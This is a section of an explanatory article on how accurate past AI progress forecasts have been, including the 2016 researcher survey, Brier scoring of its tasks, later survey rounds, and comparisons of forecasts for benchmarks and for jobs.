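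### The 2016 survey, task by task

Most forecasts above concern one event or one benchmark, but *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey about 32 tasks. In May and June 2016, 352 machine-learning researchers responded. They were 21% of the researchers contacted, who had published at two leading conferences. A random group of at least 24 respondents estimated when each task would be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to.

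Levermore (2023) checked which tasks AI systems had publicly achieved by February 2023. The table lists 15 of the 32 tasks, with the year by which the researchers thought each had an even chance of being achieved.

| Task | Even chance by | Done by February 2023? |
|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of Angry Birds | 2019 | No |
| Win the World Series of Poker | 2020 | Yes |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players | 2022 | No |
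| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a typical shop worker | 2022 | No |
| Learn to sort much longer lists than those in training | 2022 | Yes |
| Beat novices at half of Atari games after 20 minutes' play | 2023 | No |
| Answer easily searched factual questions better than an expert | 2023 | Yes |
| Transcribe accented speech in noise as well as a typical person | 2024 | Yes |
| Write simple algorithms in readable Python | 2024 | Yes |
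| Do telephone banking as well as human operators | 2024 | No |
| Assemble any LEGO set | 2024 | No |
| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2026 | No |
| Make a video of a scene from a new angle | 2028 | Yes |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | No |
| Routinely prove new theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | No |

Levermore judged that ten of the 32 tasks had been achieved, close to the nine or so that the forecasts implied. The totals were close because two opposite errors offset each other. Under the forecasts, eight tasks had at least an even chance of being achieved by then, but only four of them had been. The other four were three games and folding laundry. Six other tasks were achieved earlier than forecast, and nearly all of them involved language, speech or code.

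He also calculated a Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting error:

Brier score = average of (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The superforecasters' 2.3% for Olympiad gold gives a poor score of about 0.95, while always saying 50% gives 0.25. Levermore rounded most forecasts down to 10%, 50% or 90%. Six of the 24 tasks at 10% happened, seven tasks were at 50%, and the only task at 90% happened:

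(6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 + 7 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.01)/32 ≈ 0.21

Tasks that AI mastered earlier than forecast account for about 70% of the total error, although rounding down exaggerates their share. The researchers' forecasts would have scored worse if they had multiplied or divided every predicted wait by 1.5.

Levermore concluded that the researchers had done fairly well. But someone who knew only that AI would master ten of the 32 tasks, and so gave each a 31% chance, would also have scored 0.21. So the researchers were better at predicting how many tasks AI would master than which ones.

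The researchers expected 20 of the tasks to be feasible within ten years, and those ten years have now passed. In 2023, Levermore already counted eight of the 20 as done. Today's language models can almost certainly also write the school essay. Robots probably still can't fold laundry as fast as a shop worker, since people outperform them at household tasks.

The mathematics forecasts already look much too slow, though they are not due for decades. This is clearest for the Putnam, which was forecast for 2050, given the 2026 results at the Olympiad and on FrontierMath. The date for publishable theorems is harder to judge. *Hurtling through 2026* (Planned Obsolescence, 2026) reports that AI agents settled more than a dozen open questions with formally checked proofs or counterexamples, but that some readers doubted whether the agents could write the papers on their own. The 2016 wording also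 required the system to choose the theorems and prove them routinely.

### How later rounds of the survey moved

The survey's main question concerned "high-level machine intelligence", which means machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the year by which researchers saw an even chance of it in each round:

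| Survey round | Even chance by | Years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 45 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 37 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 24 |
| Late 2024 | 2042 | 18 |

The forecast date hardly changed in the first six years, then moved 12 years earlier between 2022 and 2023. ChatGPT was released between those two rounds. The samples differed between rounds, so the changes don't show how individuals revised their views. The latest round analysed responses from 1,580 people who had published across six venues, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented.

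*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) considers whether the shorter forecast times reflect real progress or an old habit of placing general AI 15 to 25 years away. The two latest answers fall within that range, but the 2016 and 2022 answers were well outside it, so the habit cannot explain the whole series. It may still affect the recent answers.

The wording of the question affects forecasts at least as much as several years of progress do. The latest survey round gave a date of 2042 for automating all tasks but 2098 for automating all occupations, although the two questions are logically similar. In 2016, respondents asked for the year when high-level machine intelligence would have a 50% chance of existing put it 40 years away, but those asked for the probability after 40 years said only 30%. Because the answers are so inconsistent, the exact dates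 deserve little weight.

### Benchmark scores and jobs

The examples so far suggest that people expect benchmark scores to rise too slowly and machines to take over jobs too quickly. A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 allows a better comparison, because the same people forecast both kinds of outcome. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports these median forecasts:

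| Question | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research tasks (human expert = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity contest tasks | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | 0.6% |

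Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exact, two were too low and one was too high. The last may have been too high because SWE-bench's faulty tests made a score of 88% hard to reach for a model that had not seen the solutions.

Revenue had the largest proportional error that went against the simple pattern, growing almost twice as much as expected. The forecast was too low partly because it started from an outdated figure of $4.7 billion, but threefold growth from the correct $6.4 billion would still have given only $19.2 billion. Revenue measures what customers pay for AI, so the use of AI outside tests grew faster than these forecasters expected, even though they were unusually confident about AI progress.

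Some forecasts for tests and games also overestimated the speed of progress, including Simon and Newell's for chess and the 2016 researchers' for StarCraft and Angry Birds. A division by type of work fits the record better. Since about 2021, forecasts have mostly underestimated the speed of progress in mathematics, code and language, but have more often overestimated it for physical work and whole jobs.

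Reliability may explain why whole jobs take longer. If a system gets each step of a 100-step job right 99% of the time, it completes the whole job without a mistake only 37% of the time. It would still get a nearly perfect score on a benchmark that tested each step separately. Driving and medicine also require approval from regulators, and mistakes in either can kill someone.

Planned Obsolescence compares a small set of one forecaster's predictions with what happened. In January 2026 the author gave AI an 80% chance of solving the year's hardest Olympiad problem and a 20% chance of organising a wedding for 100 guests. By August AI had solved the problem but was still far from organising the wedding. This fits the reliability explanation, but a 20% forecast is not wrong just because the event hasn't happened. After scoring the milestones with help from two AI models, the author judged that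 overall they were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted.

The difference between benchmark and job forecasts may be partly due to who made them. Many of the fast forecasts about jobs came from founders and famous researchers speaking in public, while most of the slow benchmark forecasts are survey medians. Todd (2026), in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, reviewed predictions about the last 18 months and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. A fair test would need the same people to forecast many jobs and many benchmarks over the same years.

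### Vague terms and memorable misses

Several of these verdicts depend on how one reads the forecast. Levermore counted the World Series of Poker as feasible, but Pluribus's match did not have the unequal chip counts of a tournament. His negative verdict on StarCraft is also debatable, because a well-funded laboratory might have beaten the best players if it had kept trying. Rethink Priorities reports that he changed his verdicts on StarCraft and on explaining game moves, which raised the Brier score from 0.19 to 0.21.

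Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, gave a 60% chance that deep learning would lead to progress in StarCraft. He had chosen a top-three finish in a yearly tournament as his measure. The best deep learning program came fourth, so he marked the forecast false, though he acknowledged that a looser reading would have made it true.

A small change in a forecast's wording can also shift the date it comes true by years. Metaculus' *When will an open-source AI win a Gold Medal* (2021) is about the Mathematical Olympiad, but it excludes closed systems such as those that reached gold level in 2025. Simon and Newell also predicted that a computer would discover and prove an important new theorem within ten years. In 1996, a program settled the Robbins conjecture, a long-open question in algebra. Their forecast was too early by about 30 years or closer to 60, depending on which theorems count as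 important.

People also remember failed bold predictions better than cautious ones that came true. The AI Forecast Ledger says it collects the "loudest" public predictions, and only one of the five it has settled came true. *2025 in AI predictions* includes Musk's claim that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, and rates it mostly false. Such lists can give the impression that AI forecasts generally predict progress too soon, while lists of surprising benchmark results can give the opposite impression.

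Larger sets of forecasts chosen before the results were known are less open to this problem. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* cites a 2021 analysis of 64 AI questions on Metaculus, which found only weak and inconclusive evidence that forecasters expected faster progress than occurred. The large errors on MATH and the Olympiad came later, so the average error may have changed direction as language models improved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, individual forecasters did no better across all subjects than a simple algorithm that extended the current trend. However, many of those questions involved quantities that change slowly, and in Go, extending the trend missed the date of AlphaGo by about eight years.
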